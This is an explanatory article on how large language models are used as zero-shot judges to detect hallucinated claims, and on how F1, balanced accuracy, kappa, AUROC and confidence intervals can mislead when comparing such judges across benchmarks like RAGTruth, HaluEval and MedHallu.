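# Zero-shot detection of hallucinated claims by large language models

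## What the model is asked to decide

In zero-shot hallucination detection, a large language model decides whether a text contains invented or false information, without having been trained for that task or shown solved examples. Large language models are programs that learn from huge collections of text to predict the next word, and they run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their output is fluent even when it is false, so an invented court ruling reads much like a real one. Researchers call such false output a hallucination. One inexpensive way to catch hallucinations before acting on them is to ask a language model whether the text contains any, often using a different model from the one that wrote it.

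The model that wrote the text is the generator, and the model that checks it is the judge. The judge receives a claim, which is a checkable statement, usually one sentence or one fact from a longer answer. In most studies it also receives a source, the text used as evidence. It returns a verdict of either supported or hallucinated. Researchers compare the verdicts with human labels and usually summarize the results with an F1 score, which combines the share of flagged claims that are hallucinated with the share of hallucinated claims that the judge flagged. It is still unclear how well models can detect hallucinations without being trained to, and how well an F1 score measures that ability, partly because studies use the same name for different tasks.

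### Supported, contradicted and absent

An example source reads, "The Forth Bridge opened in March 1890. It carries two railway tracks across the Firth of Forth, in Scotland." A generator might make the following three claims from it.

| Claim | What the source has on it | Faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Forth Bridge is a railway bridge. | Supports it | Supported | True |
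| The Forth Bridge opened in 1910. | Contradicts it | Hallucinated | False |
| UNESCO made the Forth Bridge a World Heritage Site in 2015. | Nothing | Hallucinated | True |

Faithfulness means that the source supports the claim, and factual correctness means that the claim is true. A claim can meet either standard without meeting the other. The two standards give the same result for the claims about the railway and 1910. The UNESCO claim is factually correct but not faithful, because the listing is real and the source does not mention it.

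A claim can also be faithful to the source but false, as it would be if a typing error in the source put the bridge's opening in 1980 and the claim repeated that date. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) gave their human labellers rules for both this case and the reverse, a true claim that the source doesn't support. Their test set, TRIVIA+, holds 3,224 answers to questions, each with an article as the source. Labellers mark a statement as supported if the article backs it, even if it is clearly wrong by common knowledge. One sample answer correctly called Pete Docter the chief creative officer of Pixar, but the article quoted him without giving his job title, so the expected label was "not mentioned".

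Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, put the two tests into formulas. Let $a$ be an answer, $\text{claims}(a)$ the claims in it, and $R$ the reference text. $R \models c$ means that the reference gives enough evidence for claim $c$, and $R \models \neg c$ that it contradicts $c$. A value of 1 means hallucinated:

$$y_{\text{faith}}(a,R)=\mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, c\in\text{claims}(a): R\not\models c\right]$$

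$$y_{\text{fact}}(a,R)=\mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, c\in\text{claims}(a): R\models\neg c\ \lor\ \left(\text{verifiable}(c)\land\neg\,\text{true}(c)\right)\right]$$

An answer fails on faithfulness if it makes any claim that the reference doesn't support. It fails on factual correctness if any claim contradicts the reference, or if any specific, checkable detail (a name, a date, a number) is false. A reference can fail to support a claim ($R\not\models c$) without contradicting it (which would require $R\models\neg c$), as is the case with the UNESCO claim.

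The factual formula isn't quite a pure test of truth. Under its first condition, any claim that contradicts the reference fails, even if the reference is wrong, so the correct date of 1890 would fail against the misprinted source. Vague statements can also pass because of the word "verifiable". When the question is the capital of France, Valjakka and colleagues pass the reply "I am not sure", which is unhelpful but asserts nothing false. They fail "Paris, founded in 1887" because the date is false, even though Paris is the right answer.

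How often the tests disagree depends on the material. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had annotators mark hallucinations in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. They called a hallucination intrinsic if it misused material from the article and extrinsic if it added material that a reader could not infer from the article. More than 70% of the summaries contained a hallucination, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were erroneous. For those older summarizers, then, a claim's absence from the source was a decent sign that it was false. It is a much worse sign in short-answer question sets, where the reference may be just the word "Paris" and almost any true elaboration goes beyond it. Switching the judge's instructions from one test to the other can change many of its verdicts.

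Whether to test for faithfulness or truth depends on the task. In retrieval-augmented generation, a common use of language models today, a system fetches documents and the model answers from them. Readers expect the documents to support the answer, so faithfulness is the natural test. For a general question with no document attached, people care about whether the answer is true. Summarization falls between these cases. Maynez and colleagues defended additions from background knowledge if they were true and improved the summary, and the *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also accepted that true additions could improve a summary.

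The older term "factual consistency" can mislead, because in the summarization literature it nearly always means faithfulness. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, state explicitly that their check measures agreement with the source document "without guarantee that the information is true". Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, use "faithfulness" more broadly than the formula above, to cover answers that contradict themselves and answers that ignore the user's instruction, such as answering a question that the user wanted translated.

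### One judgement, from prompt to label

Chen and colleagues printed the full prompt for their judge, and it is fairly typical. It begins with instructions to determine, from a given article alone, whether every part of an answer to a question is correct. Two lists of criteria follow. The "not hallucinated" list covers statements made outright in the article, statements that follow directly from it, and filler that makes no specific factual claim. The "hallucinated" list covers any other claim that the article doesn't support, along with anything that goes beyond reasonable inference. The article, question and answer come next, each between markers. The prompt ends with instructions to reason step by step in a marked space and then give a verdict of either "hallucination" or "no hallucination".

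Given the bridge text as the article and the UNESCO sentence as the answer, a judge that follows these instructions would write a few lines noting that the article covers the opening date and the tracks but does not mention UNESCO, and would end with "hallucination". A short program then extracts the verdict, discards the reasoning and records a 1. A good judge has to disregard what it learned in training, since a large model's training data very probably included the UNESCO listing. Some prompts address this explicitly. The prompt in *FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026) includes the rule that a well-known fact still counts as hallucinated when the context does not support it.

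Researchers must also make small decisions about how to read the model's verdict. In *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization*, Luo, Xie and Ananiadou (2023) asked ChatGPT for a yes or a no but sometimes got "partially consistent" or "mostly consistent". They counted both as inconsistent. Valjakka and colleagues required a rigid data format and dropped a reply only when a program could not repair it.

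Some studies use a score instead of a label, because a label doesn't show how close the decision was. Before producing each token (a word or a piece of one), a language model computes a probability for every token it could produce next, and Volodichev and colleagues use these probabilities to get a score. They turned off extended reasoning, restricted the output to one token, "True" for hallucinated or "False" for supported, and took the probability of "True" as the suspicion score. An answer that scores 0.7 is labelled hallucinated if the cut-off is 0.5 but not if it is 0.8, so a label made this way depends partly on whoever chose the cut-off.

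An easier way to get a number is to ask the model for one. Valjakka and colleagues had the judge write a confidence between 0 and 1 next to its label, and Luo and colleagues, in a separate task, had ChatGPT rate the consistency of a summary from 1 to 10. The model generates these numbers as text, so they may not match its token probabilities.

Prompts also differ on edge cases. In their strictest template, Volodichev and colleagues count a refusal as hallucinated if the context plainly contains the answer, and as faithful otherwise. They also count a response as hallucinated if it answers the wrong question, even if the context supports all of it. Under either of the formulas above, that response would count as faithful. Their prompts do not count omissions as hallucinations.

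### Claims, sentences and whole answers

The bridge examples were single sentences, but a chatbot's answer may run to several paragraphs, so researchers have to choose what unit of text the model judges. The smallest unit in common use is the atomic claim, which states a single fact. "The Forth Bridge, a railway bridge in Scotland, opened in 1890" contains at least three. Splitting an answer this finely shows where an error lies, but it adds a step that can itself go wrong. It also doesn't settle which test to apply. Valjakka and colleagues point out that a pipeline that checks atomic claims still needs a rule for claims that are true but absent from the reference.

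Sentences are easier to separate but harder to judge in isolation. Kryściński and colleagues checked each summary sentence against the entire source document rather than one source sentence at a time, because a summary sentence may draw on several parts of the document and a pronoun may refer to someone named a paragraph earlier. *An Empirical Survey on Long Document Summarization* (2022) describes the broader group of methods that split a summary into phrases or sentences and check each against the source.

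The whole answer is the coarsest unit and a very common one for prompted judges. In that case, nobody splits the answer into claims as in the formulas, so the model has to identify every claim itself.

When a model judges an answer in smaller units, those judgments must be combined, and usually one bad claim makes the whole answer count as unfaithful. Chen and colleagues had people label each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary (remarks with no bearing on the question), then gave the whole answer the strictest label any of its sentences received. In their example, a three-sentence answer about the Battle of Gettysburg, the article supports the first sentence, which gives the dates, and the last, which calls the battle a turning point. The answer still counts as unfaithful because the middle sentence puts the casualties at over 50,000, a figure that isn't in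 the article.

This rule makes long answers much more likely to fail. If each sentence independently had a 5% chance of containing something unsupported, a ten-sentence answer would fail with probability $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Likewise, a judge that works sentence by sentence and raises false alarms on 5% of supported sentences would wrongly fail about 40% of fully supported ten-sentence answers. Real errors cluster, so the true figures would probably be lower. Answer-level labels can also overstate a judge's accuracy. A judge that objected to the dates of Gettysburg and overlooked the casualty figure would still get credit for a correct verdict.

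### What "zero-shot" rules out

A zero-shot judge gets only an instruction and the item to judge. A few-shot judge also gets a few solved examples in the prompt. Chen and colleagues used three examples that the judge had previously got wrong, and Volodichev and colleagues wrote eight, half of them hallucinated. Developers of trained detectors instead adjust the model's weights on labelled examples of supported and hallucinated text. Examples in a prompt don't always help. Luo and colleagues found that the results shifted with the number, order and labels of the examples, so they left few-shot prompting for later work.

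Labelled data can affect results in other ways. Volodichev and colleagues used training data to pick the best of four prompt templates for each judge, and set the cut-off on a validation set. No weights changed, and some of the chosen templates contain no examples, but the resulting F1 is still somewhat higher than a person would get by writing one prompt and accepting the first verdict. Chen and colleagues report carefully hand-tuning the prompt for their zero-shot judge, which may have a similar effect if they looked at results while tuning.

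The term "zero-shot" also describes only what the experimenters did, not the model's earlier training. Huang and colleagues describe how developers first train a model on raw text, then use supervised fine-tuning on pairs of instructions and good responses. Those pairs may well include similar tasks, such as deciding whether one passage follows from another. A model tested zero-shot can therefore have already been trained on many examples of similar tasks.

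The model may even have been trained on the test items. The questions and articles in TRIVIA+ come from five public datasets released between 2016 and 2020, so any recent model could have had them in its training text, along with the reference answers. A model that has learned the right answer can detect a wrong one without using the article. Chen and colleagues collected the verdicts for newly generated answers, so only models trained after publication could have learned those.

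### From entailment classifiers to prompted chat models

Before chat models, researchers mostly treated the task as natural language inference, the problem of deciding whether one text follows from another. On 503 hand-labelled summary sentences, Kryściński and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 51.5%, against 50% for guessing, for a model trained on a standard inference dataset. Their own classifier, FactCC, reached 74% after training on sentences from news articles, many of them corrupted by swapping names, numbers or pronouns or by adding a "not". A year later, Maynez and colleagues found that entailment scores tracked human judgements of faithfulness better than the usual measures of word overlap. In March 2023, Luo and colleagues asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), without training it for the task, whether each summary was consistent with its article. Across six datasets it was comparable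 to or better than the best earlier methods, though it tended to pass summaries that shared a lot of wording with the article, regardless of their meaning. Prompted judges have since become a standard method, and Chen and colleagues found in 2026 that a plain zero-shot judge was competitive with detectors that learn from labels on answers that models had written unprompted.

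## How F1 and the related scores are computed

Researchers compare each of a judge's verdicts with the human label and count four outcomes. A hallucination that the judge flags is a true positive ($TP$), and one that it passes is a false negative ($FN$). A supported item that it flags is a false positive ($FP$), and one that it passes is a true negative ($TN$). The common scores for yes-or-no verdicts combine these counts in different ways, so two scores can rank the same pair of judges differently.

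In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran several judges on 2,675 answers from RAGTruth, a collection in which people marked unsupported passages in answers by six language models. The labels test faithfulness to the source, and 943 answers had at least one unsupported passage while the other 1,732 had none. One judge, OpenAI's general-purpose model gpt-6-sol, missed 5.9% of the hallucinated answers and wrongly flagged 28.8% of the clean ones. Another, Perplexity's pplx, which picks from a list of labels instead of writing text, missed 31.5% and wrongly flagged 3.2%. Applying these rates to those totals gives the counts below.

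| | gpt-6-sol flagged | gpt-6-sol passed | pplx flagged | pplx passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 943 hallucinated answers | 887 | 56 | 646 | 297 |
| 1,732 supported answers | 498 | 1,234 | 55 | 1,677 |

### Precision, recall and F1

Precision is the share of flagged items that are hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated items that the judge flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

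$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A judge with perfect precision and 10% recall would have an ordinary average of 0.55 but an F1 of only 0.18. For gpt-6-sol, precision is 887/1,385, or 0.64, and recall is 0.94, which gives an F1 of 0.76. For pplx, precision is 0.92 and recall is 0.69, which gives an F1 of 0.79. The two F1 scores are close, even though gpt-6-sol raises nine times as many false alarms as pplx, and pplx misses five times as many hallucinations as gpt-6-sol.

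The F1 formula leaves out true negatives, so adding a thousand obviously supported answers to the test would not change a judge's F1 if it passed them all. The omission also makes F1 depend on which class the researchers call positive. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) note in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that swapping the two classes can change the score by an arbitrary amount, and they consider this a problem whenever both kinds of error matter.

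F1 can change greatly depending on which class is treated as positive. *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a trained detector on a version of RAGTruth made up of single claims, 1,266 hallucinated and 15,045 supported. The detector caught 984 of the hallucinated claims, missed 282, and wrongly flagged 1,396 supported ones. Its F1 is 0.54 if "hallucinated" is the positive class and 0.94 if "supported" is. The higher figure is less impressive than it looks, because labeling every claim "supported" would score 0.96.

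What an F1 of 0.8 means depends on how the paper computes it. Chen and colleagues report F1 for the hallucinated class, Liu and colleagues average the F1 scores of the two classes, and some others weight that average by class size.

### Scores that use both classes

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 for the hallucinated class and the F1 for the supported class. Weighted F1 is the same average, except that each class counts in proportion to its share of the test set. Balanced accuracy averages the recall of the two classes:

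$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac12\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN}+\frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

Cohen's kappa starts from plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, and corrects it for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{accuracy}-\text{chance}}{1-\text{chance}}$$

Here "chance" is how often the verdicts and labels would match if the judge assigned the same number of flags at random. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

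| Score on the 2,675 answers | gpt-6-sol | pplx |
|---|---|---|
| F1, hallucinated class | 0.762 | 0.786 |
| F1, supported class | 0.817 | 0.905 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.789 | 0.845 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.797 | 0.863 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.827 | 0.827 |
| Accuracy | 0.793 | 0.868 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.590 | 0.694 |

The judges gpt-6-sol and pplx are tied on balanced accuracy, but their kappas differ by ten points. Balanced accuracy gives the two error rates equal weight whatever the size of the classes, and pplx's extra misses almost cancel gpt-6-sol's extra false alarms. The other scores depend on the number of errors. Supported answers outnumber hallucinated ones by almost two to one in this set, so gpt-6-sol's higher false-alarm rate leads to more errors overall, 554 compared with 352 for pplx. Liu and colleagues recommend reporting the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately, since readers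 can't tell from a balanced accuracy of 82.7% which kind of error a judge tends to make.

Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, showed that balanced accuracy, which he calls macro recall, stays the same when the class sizes change but the judge's error rates don't, while macro-F1, weighted F1 and kappa all change. He also showed that, with two classes, a judge that guesses always gets a balanced accuracy of 0.5, a kappa of 0 and a macro-F1 of at most 0.5. Its weighted F1 can be higher than 0.5, and he found no clear reason to prefer weighted F1 to plain accuracy.

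Opitz found that "macro-F1" has two meanings. Some researchers average the F1 scores of the classes, as above. Others average the precisions and the recalls separately, then take the harmonic mean of the two. The results can differ by as much as 0.5. For gpt-6-sol, the second method gives 0.812 instead of 0.789. Opitz also found that only 23.8% of 42 overview papers from SemEval, an annual series of language-processing contests, gave a formula for their score. One team discovered too late that the contest organizers were using the other macro-F1.

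AUROC is for judges that return a suspicion score instead of a label. It is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen supported one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three hallucinated claims score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two supported claims score 0.6 and 0.2. The hallucinated claim scores higher in five of the six pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. AUROC doesn't require a cut-off or depend on the class sizes.

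If a judge gives only yes-or-no labels, its AUROC equals its balanced accuracy. Let $r$ be the recall and $f$ the false-alarm rate. A random pair of one hallucinated and one correct claim is in the right order with probability $r(1-f)$ and tied with probability $rf+(1-r)(1-f)$. The AUROC is the first probability plus half the second, which simplifies to $\frac12(1+r-f)$, the balanced accuracy.

### The judge that flags everything

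An F1 score needs something to be compared with, and the natural comparison is a judge that flags every item without reading it. Let $p$ be the prevalence, the share of the $n$ items that are hallucinated. This judge catches all $pn$ hallucinated items, misses none, and raises $(1-p)n$ false alarms, so

$$F_1=\frac{2pn}{2pn+(1-p)n}=\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

A judge that flags every item has an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$, where $p$ is the proportion of items that are hallucinated. This is 0.67 when half the items are hallucinated, 0.52 at 35%, and about 0.31 at 18%. Flipping a coin for each item would do worse. At 35% prevalence, its precision is 0.35 and its recall 0.5, for an F1 of 0.41. Lipton and colleagues prove that if a judge has no information about which items are hallucinated, its expected F1 rises with each additional item it flags, so it does best by flagging them all. $2p/(1+p)$ is therefore the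 highest expected F1 a judge can achieve without this information, and a reported F1 means little unless it is compared with this figure.

Chen and colleagues tested one zero-shot judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5, on four question-answering datasets, and comparing the datasets changes how the results look. HaluEval, in the first row, contains wrong answers that ChatGPT wrote on request. The answers in the other three datasets came from models answering the questions normally.

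| Test set | Share hallucinated | F1 for flagging everything | Judge's F1 | Judge's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 50% | 0.67 | 0.825 | 0.815 |
| Dolly | 44.5% | 0.62 | 0.651 | 0.692 |
| TRIVIA+ | 35% | 0.52 | 0.694 | 0.766 |
| RAGTruth, questions only | about 18% | 0.31 | 0.617 | 0.825 |

The judge's F1 was highest on HaluEval and lowest on RAGTruth, but its balanced accuracy was slightly higher on RAGTruth than on HaluEval. If half of the RAGTruth answers had been hallucinated and the judge had kept the same error rates, its F1 there would have been 0.83, so the class sizes account for the whole F1 gap between the two sets. Class sizes don't account for the lower F1 on Dolly and TRIVIA+, where balanced accuracy was also lower. On Dolly, the judge's F1 was only 0.03 higher than flagging every answer would give.

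The 18% for RAGTruth is calculated from the precision, recall and accuracy that Chen and colleagues report on the test portion. They give 29.1% for the whole question-answering part of the data. The rate can differ even more between studies that use RAGTruth. The answers judged by gpt-6-sol and pplx include summaries and descriptions of data tables, and 35% of them are hallucinated, compared with 8% in the version that Bergeron and colleagues used. Flagging every answer gives an F1 of 0.52 on the version with 35% hallucinated answers, 0.31 on the one with 18% and 0.14 on the one with 8%, so F1 scores on RAGTruth from different papers can't be compared directly.

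### The same judges at other prevalences

Real traffic may contain far fewer hallucinations than a test set, especially if the researchers selected for them. A judge's F1 at another prevalence is easy to work out from its recall $r$ and false-alarm rate $f$:

$$F_1(p)=\frac{2pr}{pr+p+(1-p)f}$$

Setting $r=f=1$ gives back the flag-everything formula. For the two judges from before, the results are as follows.

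| Share hallucinated | Flag everything | gpt-6-sol | pplx |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 18% | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| 35% (as tested) | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 70% | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

At 5% prevalence, 50 of every 1,000 answers would be hallucinated. gpt-6-sol would catch 47 of them and raise about 273 false alarms, so only one flag in seven would be right. pplx would catch 34 and raise about 30 false alarms, so roughly half of its flags would be right. The F1 ranking reverses at a prevalence of about 40%, so a balanced test set would have put gpt-6-sol first. At 70%, pplx scores slightly below a judge that flags everything, although its detection and false-alarm rates are the same as at 5%.

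This arithmetic assumes that the error rates stay fixed as prevalence changes, and they may not. A better generator makes fewer errors, but the remaining ones could be harder to detect. Opitz calls this kind of projection idealized for this reason. He still recommends publishing the recall of each class, because a reader can use those recalls and a guess at the new class sizes to estimate precision on a new data set, but can't do the reverse with published precision figures.

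At 5%, the choice of judge depends on what happens to flagged answers. Catching 13 more hallucinations may justify 273 false alarms if a person spends a few seconds rechecking each flagged answer, but probably doesn't if the system deletes those answers.

### Tuning the cut-off

Computing F1 for a judge that returns a suspicion score requires a cut-off, and researchers often pick the one that maximizes F1. F1 is $2TP$ divided by the sum of the number of flagged items and the number of hallucinated items. Flagging one more item, whose probability of being hallucinated is $s$, adds $2s$ to the expected numerator and 1 to the denominator, so the ratio rises only if $2s$ is larger than the current F1. Lipton and colleagues show that the best cut-off is therefore half of the best achievable F1 when the scores are accurate probabilities.

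If the best achievable F1 is 0.6, for instance, the judge should flag anything with at least a 30% chance of being hallucinated. The cut-off is never above 50%, and it falls as the task gets harder. It also depends on the other items in the test. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, an item with a 10% chance of being positive should be flagged if every other item in the batch is less likely to be positive, but not if the others all have a 50% chance, because the cut-off is then about a third. The rule therefore has the flaw that whether a claim counts as hallucinated depends on which other claims are in the file.

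Finding the best cut-off requires labelled examples, so an F1 tuned this way is not strictly zero-shot. Volodichev and colleagues tuned the cut-off on a separate validation set. For the methods that return scores, Chen and colleagues tuned it on the test set, because the share of hallucinated answers differed between their validation and test sets. They acknowledge that this choice may make the F1 values optimistic. Their zero-shot judge returned plain labels, so it had no cut-off to tune, which makes its competitive results a little more impressive.

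A fixed rule needs no labelled data. The judges in the RAGTruth example gave a probability for each label, and Liu and colleagues took whichever was higher, which amounts to a cut-off of 50%. This is zero-shot, but it may give a lower F1 than a cut-off tuned on labelled data.

Tuning the cut-off can also make a nearly useless detector look passable. Chen and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT, which asks a model the same question several times and treats disagreement between the answers as a sign of hallucination. On RAGTruth its AUROC was 0.58, only slightly above the 0.5 expected by chance. With the cut-off chosen for F1, it flagged about 80% of all answers and reached a recall of 0.94, a precision of 0.21 and an F1 of 0.34. This is close to flagging every answer, which would have given an F1 of 0.31 and is the best policy for F1 when a detector has no information.

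### When skewed labels flatter a metric

A detector that flags everything can score well on a set where most items are hallucinated. Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, where they compared a GPT-4 judge with several automatic metrics. Part of their data came from Begin, a benchmark of replies by older dialogue systems, each paired with the knowledge it was supposed to draw on. After they dropped the replies that annotators had labelled generic, about 83% of the remaining replies in the CMU subset and about 82% in the TC subset were hallucinated.

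Each continuous metric was converted to labels using the cut-off that maximized its weighted F1. Two of the metrics were a pretrained consistency evaluator and K-BertScore, which measures how similar a reply is in meaning to its source. Both got a weighted F1 of 0.75 on CMU and 0.74 on TC. GPT-4 got 0.84 on CMU but only 0.71 on TC, where it appeared to be the weakest of the three.

The label counts give a different picture. On TC, the consistency evaluator and K-BertScore each flagged 3,804 of the 3,805 replies. On CMU they flagged all but one and all but three of 2,950. A combined metric that Kulkarni and colleagues had built themselves also flagged all but one reply in each subset. The scores are what the arithmetic predicts for a judge that reads nothing. Flagging everything gives the hallucinated class an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$ and a weight of $p$, while the supported class gets an F1 of zero,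 so the weighted F1 is

$$\frac{2p^2}{1+p}$$

which is 0.75 at 83% and 0.74 at 82%. The random baseline in the paper, 0.50 to 0.56, was much too low a bar for these two subsets.

GPT-4 flagged only 1,993 of the TC replies. Based on its published precision and recall, it caught about 62% of the hallucinated replies and correctly passed about 90% of the supported ones, for a balanced accuracy of roughly 0.76. The metrics that outscored it had a balanced accuracy of 0.50. On a third subset, WoW, where 61% of the replies were hallucinated, K-BertScore again flagged all but one reply, and its weighted F1 fell to 0.47, compared with 0.77 for GPT-4.

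The skew also made the metrics seem to agree. On CMU and TC, the consistency evaluator and K-BertScore were right on more than 80% of the same replies. They also overlapped heavily with better metrics, because most replies were hallucinated and these two metrics flagged nearly all replies. Kulkarni and colleagues call this a "mirage" of success, which they found by counting the replies each metric had flagged.

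### Small test sets

Even a well-chosen score is an estimate, since a different sample of answers would have given a somewhat different number. F1 is especially sensitive to the sample because it leaves out true negatives. If pplx had been tested on 100 answers at the same rates, it would have caught about 24 hallucinations and made about 13 errors, and its F1 of 0.79 would have been calculated from those 37 answers. Missing three more hallucinations would have lowered its F1 to 0.72. A rough 95% interval, the range meant to contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples, runs from about 0.67 to 0.90. Many of the differences papers report between judges or prompts would be smaller than the width of this interval.

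Most studies give no interval for F1 at all, according to *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score* (2023). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends printing the number of questions and the standard error next to every score. The usual way to get an error bar for an accuracy $\hat\theta$ on $N$ items is

$$\hat\theta\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)}{N}}$$

This relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small test sets with known true accuracy and found these intervals too narrow. With 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and the percentage was lower for smaller sets. If a model gets every item right, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if there were no uncertainty.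 For accuracy, they recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older formula that works better near 0 and 1. Neither formula applies directly to F1, because F1 isn't an average over items. For such scores, they favour Bayesian methods.

The formula also assumes the items are independent. Ten claims from one answer share a source and often a topic, so a judge that misreads the source may get several of them wrong. A test set of 500 claims from 50 answers therefore provides less information than one of 500 claims from 500 answers. A standard correction exists for such clusters, but Bowyer and colleagues found that it also gave unreliable intervals when there was little data.

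Running two judges on the same items makes them easier to compare, because both face the same easy and hard cases and the analyst can study the difference directly. But even with 2,675 RAGTruth answers, the 95% interval for the difference in balanced accuracy between pplx and a third judge, jev, ran from −1.4 to 1.6 points, with an estimate of 0.1.

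## Tests with deliberately inserted errors

Labelling hallucinations by hand is slow, and people often disagree about the labels. Many researchers avoid these problems by inserting errors into text they trust. Someone who changes "1890" to "1910" in "The Forth Bridge opened in March 1890" already knows that the new sentence is hallucinated, where the error is, and what kind it is. Researchers can make such changes by hand or use a rule-based program or a language model. The unaltered text usually serves as the supported example.

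### A wrong answer for every right one

In *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) used this method on a large scale. They collected 10,000 questions with correct answers, 10,000 dialogue replies and 10,000 news summaries from existing datasets. For each one, ChatGPT received the correct version and the background text, and wrote a wrong version meant to sound plausible. The instructions for questions listed four kinds of error: contradicting the background text, misunderstanding the question, answering too generally or too specifically, and drawing a conclusion the text doesn't support. In the sample, "U.S. Highway 60" becomes "U.S. Highway 70".

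ChatGPT wrote two wrong versions of each item, and a second prompt had it choose between them. That prompt contained examples of picking a right answer over a wrong one, but both of the real candidates were wrong, so ChatGPT would tend to pick the one that looked more correct. Li and colleagues added this step to make the test harder. (HaluEval also includes 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT replies that people labelled, which contain natural errors.)

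Each judge received either the right or the wrong version, chosen at random, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy.

| Judge | Questions | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 62.6% | 72.4% | 58.5% |
| Claude 2 | 69.8% | 64.7% | 57.8% |
| GPT-3 | 49.2% | 50.0% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca (7B) | 6.7% | 17.6% | 20.6% |

Alpaca's scores are far below chance, most likely because it often failed to give a usable yes or no.

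These first scores are accuracies, not F1, and they aren't strictly zero-shot, because the judge's prompt contained solved examples. For questions and dialogue, the prompt also left out the background text and instructed the judge to rely on world knowledge, so the judge had to check facts from memory. Much of ChatGPT's low first score on questions came from the missing source. When Li and colleagues added facts retrieved from Wikipedia, its accuracy rose from 62.6% to 76.8%, though on dialogue it gained only 1.4 points. Claude Sonnet 3.5 reached 81.5% when Chen and colleagues later tested it on the questions with the source and no solved examples.

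Labels made this way can also be wrong. Chen and colleagues point out that a model may write something true when told to write something false, and that the "correct" text may also contain an error. One of HaluEval's sample items has the second problem. The article, about a neglected chameleon found at Marl Park, never mentions Cardiff. The hallucinated summary puts the animal in "a Cardiff park", but the summary labelled correct puts it in Cardiff Bay, so it is also unfaithful to the article.

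### Errors that had already fooled a model

In *MedHallu*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) sorted inserted errors by difficulty. They took 10,000 questions and answers from PubMedQA, a dataset based on biomedical research papers, and had the model Qwen2.5-14B write a false answer to each, within 10% of the true answer's length. Three other models (GPT-4o mini, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B) then compared the true and false answers, without the source, and chose which seemed more accurate. A false answer was "hard" if it fooled all three, "medium" if it fooled two and "easy" if it fooled one. If it fooled none, Qwen2.5-14B tried again with feedback. After five failed attempts, the researchers kept the version closest in meaning to the true answer and labeled it easy.

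They then tested 14 models as zero-shot judges of single answers. The table gives F1 for seven of them.

| Judge | Easy | Medium | Hard | All | All, with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.844 | 0.758 | 0.625 | 0.737 | 0.877 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.773 | 0.611 | 0.483 | 0.619 | 0.852 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.783 | 0.603 | 0.446 | 0.607 | 0.841 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.667 | 0.602 | 0.556 | 0.606 | 0.676 |
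| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.733 | 0.528 | 0.402 | 0.553 | 0.839 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.679 | 0.515 | 0.372 | 0.522 | 0.797 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.693 | 0.512 | 0.347 | 0.515 | 0.838 |

Flagging every answer as hallucinated would give an F1 of about 0.67, and without the source, GPT-4o was the only one of the 14 models to beat that. This estimate comes from Qwen2.5-3B's results with the source. Its precision of 0.514 and its F1 together imply a recall of about 99%. It was flagging nearly every answer, so about half of the answers must have been hallucinated.

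The other models weren't all guessing. GPT-4o mini's precision of 0.772 implies that it caught half of the false answers and wrongly flagged about 15% of the true ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.68. Its F1 is low because it flagged relatively few answers. Qwen2.5-3B has almost the same F1 without the source, but its precision of 0.495 implies that it flagged about 78% of the false answers and 80% of the true ones, so it couldn't tell them apart. Pandit and colleagues cite this model's F1 as evidence that detection ability doesn't necessarily depend on size, but the score seems to come from how often the model flagged answers as hallucinated.

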